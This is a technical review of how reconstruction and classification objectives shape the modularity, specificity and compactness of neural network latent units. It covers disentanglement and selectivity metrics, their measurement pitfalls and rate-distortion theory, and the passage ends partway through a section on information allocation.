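# Modularity and specificity of latent dimensions under reconstruction and classification objectives

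## The two objectives and the two properties

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into successive lists of numbers called layers. Each number in a hidden layer is the value of a unit, or latent dimension. Some networks are trained to reproduce their input (the reconstruction objective) and others to name its class (the classification objective), and the two kinds often spread information over their units differently. A natural guess is that classification pushes each unit towards a single class because the task is discrete, while reconstruction doesn't push units to specialise because it is continuous.

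Most of the evidence suggests that neither loss function by itself favours specialised units. The observed differences depend largely on how much of the input a network must keep and on constraints its designers place on the units, such as a ban on negative activity or a penalty on total activity. "Specialised" can also mean two different things. A unit is modular if it carries information about only one property of the input, and specific if it responds to only a narrow set of values. It can be either one without being the other.

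*SEMASIA* (2026), a large dataset of latent representations, shows a typical difference between the two objectives. It includes classifiers and a convolutional autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it) trained on the same three image benchmarks. The classifiers' latent spaces had well-defined clusters, while the autoencoder's had only a modest grouping for handwritten digits and items of clothing, probably because members of those classes look alike. But weaker clusters do not show that the autoencoder's units are less specialised, because rotating the whole cloud of points would leave every cluster intact while changing what each unit responds to.

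### Two losses on one bottleneck

Both objectives can act on the same hidden layer. An encoder $\phi$ maps an input $x$ to a list of units $z = \phi(x)$. When this list is much shorter than the input, the layer is a bottleneck. For reconstruction, a decoder $\psi$ maps $z$ back to an estimate of the input, $\hat{x} = \psi(z)$, and training usually minimises the squared error

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2 .$$

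Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $x_n$ is the $n$-th input (for an image, its list of pixel intensities) and $\hat{x}_n$ is its reconstruction. The double bars with the exponent denote the sum of the squared differences at each pixel.

For classification, a readout takes the decoder's place. It is often a single linear layer, and it gives each of $K$ classes a score $v_{n,c}$, where $c$ numbers the classes. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and training minimises the cross-entropy:

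$$p_{n,c} = \frac{e^{v_{n,c}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{v_{n,l}}}, \qquad L_{\text{cls}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_{n,y_n} .$$

Here $y_n$ is the correct class of example $n$, so the loss depends only on the probability that the network assigns to that class. The loss is 0 when this probability is 1, about 0.69 when it is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

In *Classification and Reconstruction Processes in Deep Predictive Coding Networks*, Rathjens and Wiskott (2024) attached a decoder and a classifier to one encoder and trained the encoder on $\lambda L_{\text{rec}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{cls}}$. The encoder is trained as in an ordinary autoencoder when $\lambda = 1$ and as in an ordinary classifier when $\lambda = 0$.

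Both losses depend on the units only through the output, and a flexible decoder or readout can undo many rearrangements of activity among the units. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (Kalinin, 2026) uses this freedom to analyse variational autoencoders (VAEs), which add noise to the bottleneck and penalise latent distributions that differ from a standard normal distribution. Shifting, stretching or mixing the latent coordinates changes the penalty but not the reconstruction term, because the neighbouring layers compensate.

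### What the usual contrast bundles together

Continuous reconstruction and discrete classification differ in two ways. The first is how much of the input the latent representation must preserve. *Constrained latent state modeling* (2026) notes that reconstruction objectives tend to preserve all observable variability, including nuisances such as noise, recording conditions and traits of the individual subject. A digit classifier can discard the slant and thickness of the strokes, but an autoencoder that discards them reconstructs the pixels less accurately. A bottleneck with too few units forces the autoencoder to discard some variation or combine several kinds, but the reconstruction objective still favors keeping whatever affects many pixels.

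The other difference is whether the target is a number or a category. Squared error grows with distance, so if the true position is 0.5, a guess of 0.4 gives a much smaller error than a guess of 0.9. Cross-entropy does not account for distance between classes, as *Regression as Classification* (Stewart, Bach and colleagues, 2022) points out. The paper studies the common practice of converting a numerical target into a categorical one. The engineer divides the range from 0 to 1 into $k$ bins and labels each example with the bin whose midpoint is nearest. A classifier then learns to predict the bin, and averaging the midpoints, weighted by the predicted probabilities, gives back a number. This conversion changes little besides the form of the target, because the input and the quantity to predict stay the same.

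Crossing the two differences gives four combinations.

| | Target is a number | Target is a category |
|---|---|---|
| Much of the input must be kept | Image autoencoder that reproduces pixel intensities | Prediction of text tokens (words or pieces of words) |
| Only a chosen property must be kept | Regression to an object's position | Object classification |

The top right cell includes the language models BERT and GPT, whose training Rathjens and Wiskott count as reconstruction. BERT fills in masked tokens, and GPT continues a sequence one token at a time. Each target is one item from a fixed vocabulary, so the loss is a cross-entropy, but the network still has to retain a great deal about the passage. The fit is imperfect because these models predict missing tokens rather than copy a whole input through a bottleneck. Image generators that sort pixel intensities into bins fit better, and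 Stewart and colleagues cite one that improved on earlier regression-based generators.

An image autoencoder and an object classifier differ on both axes of the table. *SEMASIA* compares such a pair and concludes that the classification objective drives the class structure. That is a fair description of the pair, but the comparison cannot show whether the structure comes from the label being discrete or from the classifier being free to discard everything else about the image. A third network, trained on the same images to predict a continuous property, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

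"Continuous" can also describe the latent units, whatever the target is. The vector-quantised VAE (VQ-VAE) is trained to reconstruct its input, but it does so from entries in a learned codebook, so its latents are discrete. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) included it among six architectures in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*. They measured a unit's causal effect by sweeping the unit through a continuous range, and the measured effect was near zero for the VQ-VAE. They attributed this to the measure, not the network.

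Real-valued units can behave almost discretely too. Kalinin solves the case of a VAE with one latent unit and data that consist of two equally common prototypes, $+a$ and $-a$. The encoder places them as two bell curves centred at $+m$ and $-m$, each of width $s$, and the best decoder under squared error is

$$f(z) = a \tanh(z/\ell), \qquad \ell = s^2/m .$$

For most values of $z$, the output is close to one prototype or the other, with a transition of width $\ell$ in between. The sharpness of the transition depends on a single quantity, $R$, which increases with the distance between the prototypes and decreases with the weight of the penalty. Below $R = 1/2$, the two curves merge and the unit carries no information. Well above $1/2$, $\ell$ shrinks roughly as $1/(2 \ln R)$. Because the data come in two kinds, the unit comes to work much like a switch, even though both the unit and the loss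 are continuous.

The table also leaves out the constraints on the units. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on small images with a single lit pixel. The networks had to output two numbers from one to nine, one for the region of the image that held the pixel and one for its position within that region. When the two numbers varied independently, the hidden units separated them if activity could not go below zero and the training penalised large activities and weights, but not without these constraints. The loss on the output was the same in both cases.

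Sparse autoencoders are an even plainer counterexample to the guess about continuous tasks. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of them to reconstruct the internal activity of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, which is a list of real numbers. The training minimised squared error plus a penalty on the activity of the units. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million units, and in each of the three, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One unit was very narrow, with its strongest responses essentially all to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

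### Modularity, specificity and two companions

These properties refer to factors, the variables that generate the data, such as an object's position, colour or class. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) define three of them in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*. A representation is modular if each unit carries information about at most one factor. It is compact if only one unit, or a few, carry a given factor. It is explicit if a simple decoder, usually a linear one, can recover the factor's value from the units. Other researchers call modularity "disentanglement" and compactness "completeness". Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) adopt Ridgeway and Mozer's names in *Measuring Disentanglement*, a review of the metrics.

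Modularity limits how many factors each unit encodes, while compactness limits how many units encode each factor. For example, two units that hold the sine and cosine of an object's orientation are both modular, since each encodes only orientation, but the pair is less compact than a single unit holding the angle. The pair is arguably the better code, because it varies smoothly while the single unit jumps at 360 degrees. For this reason, and because strictly requiring compactness can make training harder, Ridgeway and Mozer leave it out of their requirements for a disentangled representation. They keep explicitness, which rules out some useless representations that modularity allows, such as a layer in which every unit tracks colour when the task is to find the object.

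Specificity concerns which values a unit responds to, whereas modularity concerns how many factors it encodes. A specific unit responds only to a narrow set of inputs, such as one class. A unit whose activity rises steadily as an object moves from the left edge of the image to the right is modular, because it encodes only position, but it is not specific, because it responds over the whole range. A unit that fires only for red squares is highly specific but not modular, because its activity is informative about both colour and shape. With four colours and four shapes, all combinations equally common, it fires for one input in sixteen, and its firing identifies both factors. Its inactivity is also informative, because when it does not fire, the probability that the object is red drops from 1/4 to 1/5.

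A unit can also have both properties, such as one that fires for anything red regardless of shape, or neither, such as one that adds position to brightness.

These verdicts depend on the list of factors. The same unit counts as modular if class is the only factor listed and "red square" is one of the classes, but not if colour and shape are listed separately. Correlated factors cause a related difficulty. In Carbonneau and colleagues' example of fruit pictures, colour depends on the type of fruit, so a unit that tracks type also carries some information about colour, even if the network has separated the two cleanly. This matters a good deal when the networks being compared include classifiers, because their training labels combine visual properties.

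### Mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists describe units that break modularity as having mixed selectivity. *Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) defines this as several statistically independent variables modulating a neuron's activity. The mixing is linear if the activity is a weighted sum of the responses to each variable, and nonlinear otherwise. The unit that adds position to brightness is linear. The red-square unit is nonlinear, because adding a response to red and a response to squares can't produce activity for red squares but none for red circles or blue squares. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* also classes the "grandmother cell", which responds to exactly one conjunction of features, as nonlinear. So the unit that looks most specialised may be an extreme case of mixing.

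Nonlinear mixing lets a simple readout separate conditions in more ways. Tye and colleagues consider two stimuli, each shown in two contexts, and three neurons. If each neuron responds to the stimulus alone or to the context alone, the four conditions form a flat rectangle in the space of activity. Replacing one neuron with a linear mixture of stimulus and context tilts the rectangle, while replacing it with a nonlinear mixture turns the four points into the corners of a tetrahedron. A simple readout compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so it divides the space with a plane. A plane can split the corners of a tetrahedron in any way, but it cannot separate one diagonal of a flat rectangle from the other. The nonlinear code generalises less well to new situations, however, because it no longer uses regularities that the conditions share.

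### One word, several meanings

Papers in this literature use "specificity" in different senses. Roy and colleagues (2025) used it to measure how concentrated the effect of changing a latent unit was in the output image. A unit that smoothly brightens one corner of the picture would score well on this measure, even though it responds over its whole range. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026), by Roy, Misra and colleagues, defines a circuit's specificity as how selectively it responds to its own group of input features, which is closer to modularity. Templeton and colleagues call a unit specific if the relevant concept is reliably present whenever the unit is active, a test that a unit for a very broad concept could pass. Here specificity means responding to a narrow set of values, which many papers call selectivity.

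The related term "monosemantic", for a unit with a single meaning, is also ambiguous, because a unit can meet one criterion for it and fail another. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria in current use, including firing on a coherent set of inputs, having a short verbal description and playing a single causal role.

The distinction matters when researchers try to understand a network by inspecting one unit at a time. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, observe that researchers usually judge modularity by the selectivity of individual neurons, and so conflate the claim that single neurons are not specialised with the claim that the network's computation is not modular. The first can be true without the second, because separate functions may occupy directions of activity that do not line up with any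 unit. Using selectivity as a proxy also biases comparisons between objectives. A class-selectivity index gives a high score to a classifier unit that fires for one class, even if that unit mixes colour, texture and shape, and a very low score to an autoencoder unit that tracks only position.

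## How to measure modularity and specificity separately

A fair comparison of an autoencoder with a classifier needs separate scores for modularity and specificity. Many published scores start from a matrix that relates every unit to every factor and reduce it to one number, as *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes. A unit's row shows how many factors the unit encodes, which is modularity, and a factor's column shows how many units encode the factor, which is compactness. Each entry records how much a unit's activity reveals about a factor but not which of the factor's values make the unit respond, so the matrix does not measure specificity.

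### The matrix

The usual entry is the mutual information between unit $z_i$ and factor $f_j$. This is the number of bits by which knowing the unit's activity reduces uncertainty about the factor:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{u,v} P(u,v)\,\log_2 \frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)} .$$

Here $u$ runs over the values of the unit, $v$ over the values of the factor, and $P$ is the frequency of each value or pair. If the unit or the factor is continuous, the researcher usually sorts its values into bins first. The entry is 0 when the unit and the factor are independent. It can't exceed the factor's entropy $H(f_j)$, the number of bits needed to specify the factor's value. A factor with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits.

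### Scores along the row: modularity

Ridgeway and Mozer compare each row with an ideal row that has a single nonzero entry. If $M$ is the number of factors and $j^*$ is the factor about which unit $i$ carries the most information, the unit's modularity is

$$\text{mod}_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_{j \neq j^*} I_{ij}^2}{(M-1)\, I_{ij^*}^2} ,$$

and the layer's score is the plain average over units. A unit that is informative about one factor scores 1, and a unit equally informative about all of them scores 0. In between, the squares make the score lenient. With two factors, a unit that carries 1 bit about the first and half a bit about the second scores 0.75. So does a unit that carries 0.002 bits and 0.001 bits, although it is practically noise.

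The DCI scores (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) use a different matrix. A researcher trains a model to predict each factor from the whole layer and records the importance $R_{ij}$ of unit $i$ for predicting factor $j$. The model can be a lasso, which is a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero, or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Disentanglement is DCI's name for modularity. In the form that Carbonneau and colleagues give, it is

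$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j} p_{ij} \log_M p_{ij}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}} .$$

The layer's score weights each $D_i$ by the unit's total importance, so an unused unit hardly counts.

Neither score corrects for correlation between factors. Dorrell and colleagues therefore measure what a unit reveals about one factor when all the others are already known. Writing $f_{-j}$ for all factors except $f_j$, they compute

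$$U_{ij} = \frac{I(z_i; f_j \mid f_{-j})}{H(f_j \mid f_{-j})}, \qquad \text{CInfoM} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i} \frac{\max_j U_{ij}}{\sum_j U_{ij}} - \frac{1}{M}}{1 - \frac{1}{M}} ,$$

where $d$ is the number of units. CInfoM stands for conditional information-theoretic modularity. It is 1 if every unit is informative about a single factor given the rest, and 0 if every unit is equally informative about all of them. For networks with a linear readout, Dorrell and colleagues also define a version that counts only linearly decodable information.

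Conditioning also exposes mixing that the ordinary matrix does not show. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are independent whole numbers from 0 to 3 and a unit fires when $A + B$ is odd. The unit carries no information about $A$ alone or $B$ alone, so its row contains only zeros. But once $B$ is known, the unit gives 1 bit of information about $A$, namely whether it is odd or even. It likewise gives 1 bit about $B$ once $A$ is known, so CInfoM is correctly 0.

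The three modularity scores agree at the extremes but not elsewhere. Suppose a unit encodes two of eight independent factors equally and ignores the other six. It scores 0.86 on Ridgeway and Mozer's formula, 0.67 on DCI disentanglement and 0.43 on CInfoM, if importance and conditional information are also equal for the two factors. If the researcher lists only those two factors, all three scores are 0. A modularity value is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the score and the list of factors.

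### Scores down the column, and across the whole layer

DCI completeness measures compactness. It applies the same entropy formula to a column:

$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{i} q_{ij} \log_d q_{ij}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{kj}} .$$

The mutual information gap (MIG) also measures compactness. For each factor it takes the difference between the two largest entries in the column and divides by the factor's entropy:

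$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} \frac{I_{(1)j} - I_{(2)j}}{H(f_j)} .$$

The gap can be perfect for a code with no modularity, although researchers often use it as a general score of disentanglement. For example, suppose one unit equals $A + 4B$, which determines both factors, and the only other unit is constant. The gap is then 1 for each factor.

Explicitness is a property of the whole layer. DCI measures it as informativeness, the accuracy of predictions made from all units together. Ridgeway and Mozer instead fit one logistic regression for each value of each factor, to separate that value from all the others, and average the areas under the ROC curves (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a random example with the value gets a higher score than a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

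Trained networks can score high on modularity and low on explicitness. *Factorized Disentangled Representation Learning for Interpretable Radio Frequency Fingerprint* (2025), a paper on telling radio transmitters apart by their signals, compares a new method with several older ones. The older methods scored high on modularity on all three datasets, but their explicitness was around 0.1 on one of them. Ridgeway and Mozer found that modularity rose and explicitness fell as they increased the weight of the penalty on the latent distribution in a VAE trained on images of video game characters.

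### A score for specificity

The most common measure of specificity comes from neuroscience. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, average a unit's activity over all the inputs of each class and compute

$$S = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}} ,$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest class average and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean activity over the other classes. A unit with the same average for every class scores 0, and a unit active for one class only scores 1. The "class" can be a value of any factor, so one unit can have a selectivity for colour and another for shape. As Morcos and colleagues point out, the index is not a measure of information, because a unit with a little information about every class gets a low value.

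Other indices with similar names behave differently. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) builds one from the class labels of the images that activate a unit most, so it describes only the unit's strongest responses. If a unit's activation rises steadily with $A$, those responses all come from $A = 3$, and the unit scores as high as one that responds only to $A = 3$. The index of Morcos and colleagues separates these two units because it also uses the weaker responses.

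### Four codes for the same two factors

A small example shows how modularity and specificity scores can differ. Two independent factors, $A$ and $B$, each take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability, and four layers encode them without losing information.

The graded code has two units, one equal to $A$ and the other to $B$. The one-hot code has eight, one for each value of each factor. The conjunctive code has sixteen, one for each pair of values, so a unit might fire only when $A = 2$ and $B = 1$. The rotated code has two units, $A + B$ and $A - B$.

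| Code | Bits per unit about its factor, or about each factor if mixed | Modularity | MIG | DCI completeness | Selectivity for $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One-hot | 0.81 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Conjunctive | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rotated | 0.66 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 for $A+B$ |

The selectivity column describes units that encode $A$, and the values in the completeness column hold if the predictor relies equally on every unit that encodes the factor. All three modularity scores give the same values.

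The graded unit for $A$ has average activities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The highest is 3 and the others average 1, so its selectivity is $(3-1)/(3+1) = 0.5$. A one-hot unit is active for one value in four, so its activity has an entropy of 0.81 bits, all of it about one factor. A conjunctive unit fires for one input in sixteen and carries about 0.13 bits of information about each factor, so its row is perfectly mixed. It is still fully selective for $A$ because it never fires for three of the four values.

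Modularity and selectivity therefore vary independently across the four codes.

The table also shows why compactness is a poor substitute for modularity. In the one-hot code, four units each carry 0.81 bits about factor $A$, so the gap between the best two is 0. The gap is also 0 for the conjunctive code, which is completely mixed. If a classifier learned one unit per class and an autoencoder learned graded units, the gap would be larger for the autoencoder and the selectivity index would be higher for the classifier, although both layers would be fully modular.

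Explicitness scores can also bias a comparison, because a test that treats values as categories favours codes that do the same. A linear regression recovers the number $A$ perfectly from any of the four codes. On Ridgeway and Mozer's measure, which tests each value separately, the one-hot and conjunctive codes still score 1, but the graded and rotated codes average about 0.83. Picking out $A = 1$ from a graded unit requires a lower and an upper threshold, but a linear boundary provides only one. Ridgeway and Mozer note that the result depends on the readout, and that such codes would be equally explicit under a Gaussian classifier.

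### Binning

Classes are already discrete, but position and brightness have to be divided into bins. Ridgeway and Mozer sorted unit activity into 20 bins of equal width. *GDLAM* (2026), a paper on learning robot actions from video, uses 20 bins with equal numbers of samples and calls this standard. The choice matters when activity is unevenly spread. Suppose a unit represents the four values of $A$ as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 10. Twenty bins of equal width put the first three levels together, which reduces the measured information from 2 bits to 0.81. Bins with equal numbers of samples keep all four levels separate.

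The number of bins for the factor also affects Ridgeway and Mozer's score, because their formula compares raw bits. Suppose a unit determines both a two-way class, which has 1 bit of entropy, and an independent position. If the researcher sorts position into four equally filled bins, it has 2 bits of entropy and the unit scores 0.75. With ten bins, position has 3.3 bits and the unit scores 0.91. CInfoM divides by each factor's entropy and gives 0 in both cases.

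Selectivity also depends on the number of bins. *Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2021) applies the selectivity index to networks that estimate distance from a single image, with distance divided into ranges. For a unit whose response rises in equal steps from zero across $K$ ranges, the index is $K/(3K-4)$, which gives 1 for two ranges, 0.5 for four and 0.38 for ten. A researcher comparing selectivity for ten digit classes with selectivity for position should therefore at least divide position into ten bins too.

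### The unit's baseline

Adding a constant to a unit's activity changes neither its information nor what a linear readout can compute from it, but it changes the selectivity index. If the graded unit runs from 3 to 6 instead of 0 to 3, its index falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Negative activity can push the index outside its range. The unit $A - B$ has average activities of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which gives a selectivity of 2.

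This can distort comparisons between objectives. Morcos and colleagues studied classifiers whose hidden units could not be negative, and *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) likewise computes the index after the nonlinearity. The bottleneck units of an autoencoder, however, can often be negative. The depth paper takes absolute values, which keeps the index between 0 and 1 and gives $A - B$ a value of 0.29, but does not remove the effect of a positive baseline. Subtracting each unit's lowest activity first would remove that effect, but would make the index somewhat sensitive to outliers.

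Selectivity can change even when the objective stays the same. Morcos and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without batch normalisation, a step that rescales each unit's activity during training. Normalisation substantially lowered class selectivity but increased the mutual information between units and classes. If an autoencoder and a classifier are compared and only one uses batch normalisation, that alone could make their selectivity differ.

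### The number of units

Classifier layers are often much wider than autoencoder bottlenecks, and width affects the scores. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested this with codes they constructed directly from known factors, without training. In one test, every unit was a linear mixture of five factors, so none was modular. DCI disentanglement still rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with ten.

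Small samples also inflate scores through accidental correlations. Joshi and colleagues computed MCC, a score that pairs each factor with a unit by their correlation, on random numbers. With one unit for every two samples, the noise scored 0.83. Having more units makes it more likely that one correlates with a factor by accident, and the expected score grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \ln d / n}$, where $d$ is the number of units and $n$ is the number of samples. In the same test, DCI disentanglement rose moderately, while $R^2$, the share of a factor's variance that a readout explains, stayed near 0.

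Inactive units also cause a problem for Ridgeway and Mozer's score, because it weights all units equally when averaging. An inactive unit's mutual information with every factor should be zero, but finite-sample estimates rarely are, so the formula compares one sampling error with another. DCI mostly avoids this problem because it weights units by importance.

### Correlated factors

Suppose $B$ copies $A$ half of the time and is otherwise random. The graded code is still perfectly modular because each unit depends on one factor. But the unit for $A$ now carries 0.45 bits of information about $B$, so its modularity score drops to 0.95 and the mutual information gap drops from 1 to 0.77. CInfoM stays at 1. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) found the same weakness in the gap and the modularity score, which never reached their maximum in a simulation when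 the factors were as dependent as possible.

Correlation among the factors can also raise a score. When Joshi and colleagues increased this correlation while keeping a linearly mixed code fixed, MCC approached 1, the value for a perfectly separated code. DCI disentanglement distinguished the mixed code from a separated one better, but it fell close to zero for the mixed code even though that code retained all the information. Joshi and colleagues recommend $R^2$ for correlated factors. $R^2$ is a good measure of how much information a layer preserves, but it cannot measure modularity because a linear readout has the same $R^2$ for the graded and the rotated code.

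CInfoM handles ordinary correlation between factors, but it is undefined when some factors completely determine another. For example, if the factors include colour, shape and a class label such as "red square", colour and shape determine the label. The label's conditional entropy is then 0, and the score requires division by zero. A researcher studying a classifier with such labels has to leave out either the label or the properties that define it.

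### Factors nobody measured

Dorrell and colleagues show that leaving a variable out of the analysis can make units that each encode a single variable look mixed. They trained a recurrent network to report its displacement from three objects as it moved through a series of rooms. The objects were scattered at random in half of the rooms and clustered along a line in the other half, so their positions were correlated. Each unit encoded the position of one object, but when the analysis included only two of the objects, the units for the third appeared to respond to both.

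No score based only on the two known objects can correct this problem. If both known objects are equally correlated with the missing one, a unit that tracks the missing object is equally informative about each, so even CInfoM gives it 0. Dorrell and colleagues suggest that some reports of mixed selectivity in the brain's navigation system may arise this way, though they expect that many of the reported neurons really do have mixed selectivity.

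Leaving factors out of the measurement can distort scores even when the factors are uncorrelated. Carbonneau and colleagues built a perfect code for eight independent factors, then scored the same code using progressively fewer of them. Ridgeway and Mozer's score fell, while DCI and the mutual information gap remained stable. This problem probably affects autoencoders more than classifiers, because encoding lighting, background and other unlabelled variation helps an autoencoder reconstruct its input. An apparent lack of modularity in autoencoders could therefore come partly from factors missing from the measurement.

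### Controlled tests of the scores

Carbonneau and colleagues also used codes defined by formula in their other tests. In one, they gradually mixed each factor into a neighbouring unit until every unit held two of the eight factors equally. Most scores based on mutual information or prediction declined, as they should. Several reached 0 at the end, the same score they give a unit that mixes all eight factors. Some older scores, which measure how well a factor held fixed can be identified from the units, stayed high throughout, and one stayed perfect.

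Carbonneau and colleagues also tested duplicated units. With a random forest, DCI completeness was 0.7 for two copies of each factor and 0.4 for four, while the mutual information gap was 0 in both cases. With the lasso, completeness was always 1 because the lasso relied on only one copy. The lasso version also scored pure noise above 0.3 on both modularity and compactness. They concluded that DCI with a random forest is the best all-round choice, although it is slow and needs careful tuning and a good deal of data. In their summary table, they do not count Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score as an accurate measure of modularity, mainly because dividing by the largest entry makes it too high.

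Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, reached a similar conclusion and proposed a replacement, the exclusivity disentanglement index (EDI). They divide each unit's information about a factor by the information that all units together carry about it. A unit's exclusivity is its largest ratio minus the root mean square of its other ratios. They then add up the exclusivities of all units that favour the same factor, cap each sum at 1 and average over the factors. They estimate the mutual information with a small neural network, so they don't need bins.

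The scores were tested on eight extreme cases that combined high or low modularity, compactness and explicitness. When two factors shared one unit and compactness was high, Ridgeway and Mozer's score was 0.75, DCI disentanglement was 0.57 and EDI's modularity score was 0.43. All three were 0.99 or higher in the modular cases. EDI also changed less than DCI as noise was added or the relation between units and factors became more nonlinear.

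These results are encouraging, but they come from the people who designed the index. The cap also lets duplicate units raise the score. For example, a pair of units scores 0.75 if one encodes $A$ completely and also whether $B$ is above 1, while the other encodes only $B$. Adding an exact copy of the mixed unit raises the score to 1, because the two copies together reach the cap. A wide, redundant layer could therefore score high even if its units are mixed. EDI's compactness score is also biased against class-specific codes, and gives the one-hot code about 0.14.

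The two sets of tests disagree about how Ridgeway and Mozer's score responds to noise and nonlinearity. Carbonneau and colleagues rate it as robust to noise but do not credit it with handling nonlinear relations. Julka and colleagues saw it fall to 0 as noise increased but remain stable under nonlinearity. Both used 20,000 samples and similar formulas, so implementation details, such as the binning, may explain the disagreement.

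The choice of score also matters for trained networks. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models and found systematic differences between the scores. Carbonneau and colleagues ranked 36 VAE configurations on each of two image datasets and found that agreement between scores was often weak and sometimes negative. Julka and colleagues compared 45 models and found that the mutual information gap correlated negatively with every other score except EDI's compactness score. This can happen because, as in the one-hot example, spreading a factor over several pure units lowers compactness but leaves modularity intact.

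### What to report together

Showing that one objective produces more specialised units than another requires at least four scores, all computed for the same factors on the same inputs.

| Property | Score | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitness | Accuracy of a linear readout on new examples, for each factor | Use $R^2$ for numbers and AUC for categories |
| Modularity | CInfoM, or DCI disentanglement with a random forest if the factors are nearly independent | Show the spread over units as well as the average |
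| Specificity | Selectivity index for each factor | Remove each unit's baseline and use equal numbers of bins |
| Compactness | DCI completeness with a random forest | Keep it separate from modularity |

Studies should report the number of active units alongside these scores and, where possible, compare layers of the same width. Joshi and colleagues also recommend scoring a random code with the same numbers of units, samples and factors, to show how much of a result could arise by chance. Carbonneau and colleagues advise repeating each measurement and reporting results for each factor, because an average can hide one badly encoded factor among several good ones.

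All of these scores except explicitness depend on the axes, so a subspace measure is needed to find separate directions that don't line up with any single unit. To test whether the network uses what a unit encodes, researchers must lesion units, which means disabling them and recording the effect.

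## Theory: what each objective must keep, and why neither picks out single units

Reconstruction usually requires a hidden layer to keep far more information than classification does, and often different information. But neither loss determines how the layer divides that information among its units.

### How many bits each target needs

Naming one of 1,000 equally common classes takes $\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$ bits, and fewer if some classes are more common. A hidden layer that supports perfect classification therefore needs to keep at most 9.97 bits of information about the input, however large the images are.

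Continuous quantities have no such ceiling, because no finite string of bits can represent them exactly, as Kipnis, Eldar and Goldsmith point out in *Analog-to-Digital Compression* (2018). The cost depends on the error one is willing to accept. For a Gaussian factor with variance $\sigma^2$ and a permitted mean squared error $D$ no larger than $\sigma^2$, the minimum number of bits is

$$R(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\sigma^2}{D} .$$

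Lecture slides from Linköping University derive this in a few steps. The information that a reconstruction carries about the factor is the uncertainty about the factor beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. What remains is at most the uncertainty of an error with variance $D$, and for a given variance no distribution is more uncertain than the Gaussian. The information is therefore at least

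$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 (2\pi e \sigma^2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 (2\pi e D) ,$$

which simplifies to the formula above. A code whose error is Gaussian and independent of the reconstruction reaches this minimum.

Encoding a Gaussian factor with an error of 1% of its variance takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 100 \approx 3.32$ bits, so one hundred independent Gaussian factors of equal variance need about 332 bits, 33 times as many as the 1,000-class label. Simple rounding followed by ideal compression needs about a quarter of a bit more per factor, or roughly 358 bits. For a given variance and error, Gaussian factors need the most bits. One hundred factors that each take two equally common values need only 100 bits, even with no error.

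The gap between 332 and 9.97 comes from how many things the network has to keep, not from the target being continuous. Predicting a single Gaussian position to within 1% takes 3.32 bits, the same as naming one of ten equally common classes.

These figures are minimums, and a classifier can keep more information than is necessary to predict the label. They also assume that the units have limited precision. A real-valued unit without noise could in principle hold any number of bits, so the limit in an ordinary autoencoder is the number of units.

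### Which information comes first

Suppose images of dogs vary in three independent Gaussian factors: lighting, background and ear shape. Their effects on the pixels have variances of 16, 4 and 1.

In the best code, each extra bit about a factor cuts its squared error to a quarter. The first bit about lighting reduces the error by 12, from 16 to 4, and the second reduces it by 3, from 4 to 1. The first bit about the background also reduces the error by 3, but the first bit about ear shape reduces it by only 0.75. The best three-bit code therefore uses two bits for lighting, one for the background and none for ear shape, which leaves an error of 1 in each factor.

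Information theorists call the general rule reverse water-filling. The encoder sets a common error level, describes each factor whose variance exceeds that level just precisely enough to bring its error down to it, and ignores the other factors. Ear shape, which has variance 1, receives no bits until the level drops below 1.

| Factor | Variance | Bits at error level 1 | Bits at error level 1/4 |
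|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 16 | 2 | 3 |
| Background | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Ear shape | 1 | 0 | 1 |

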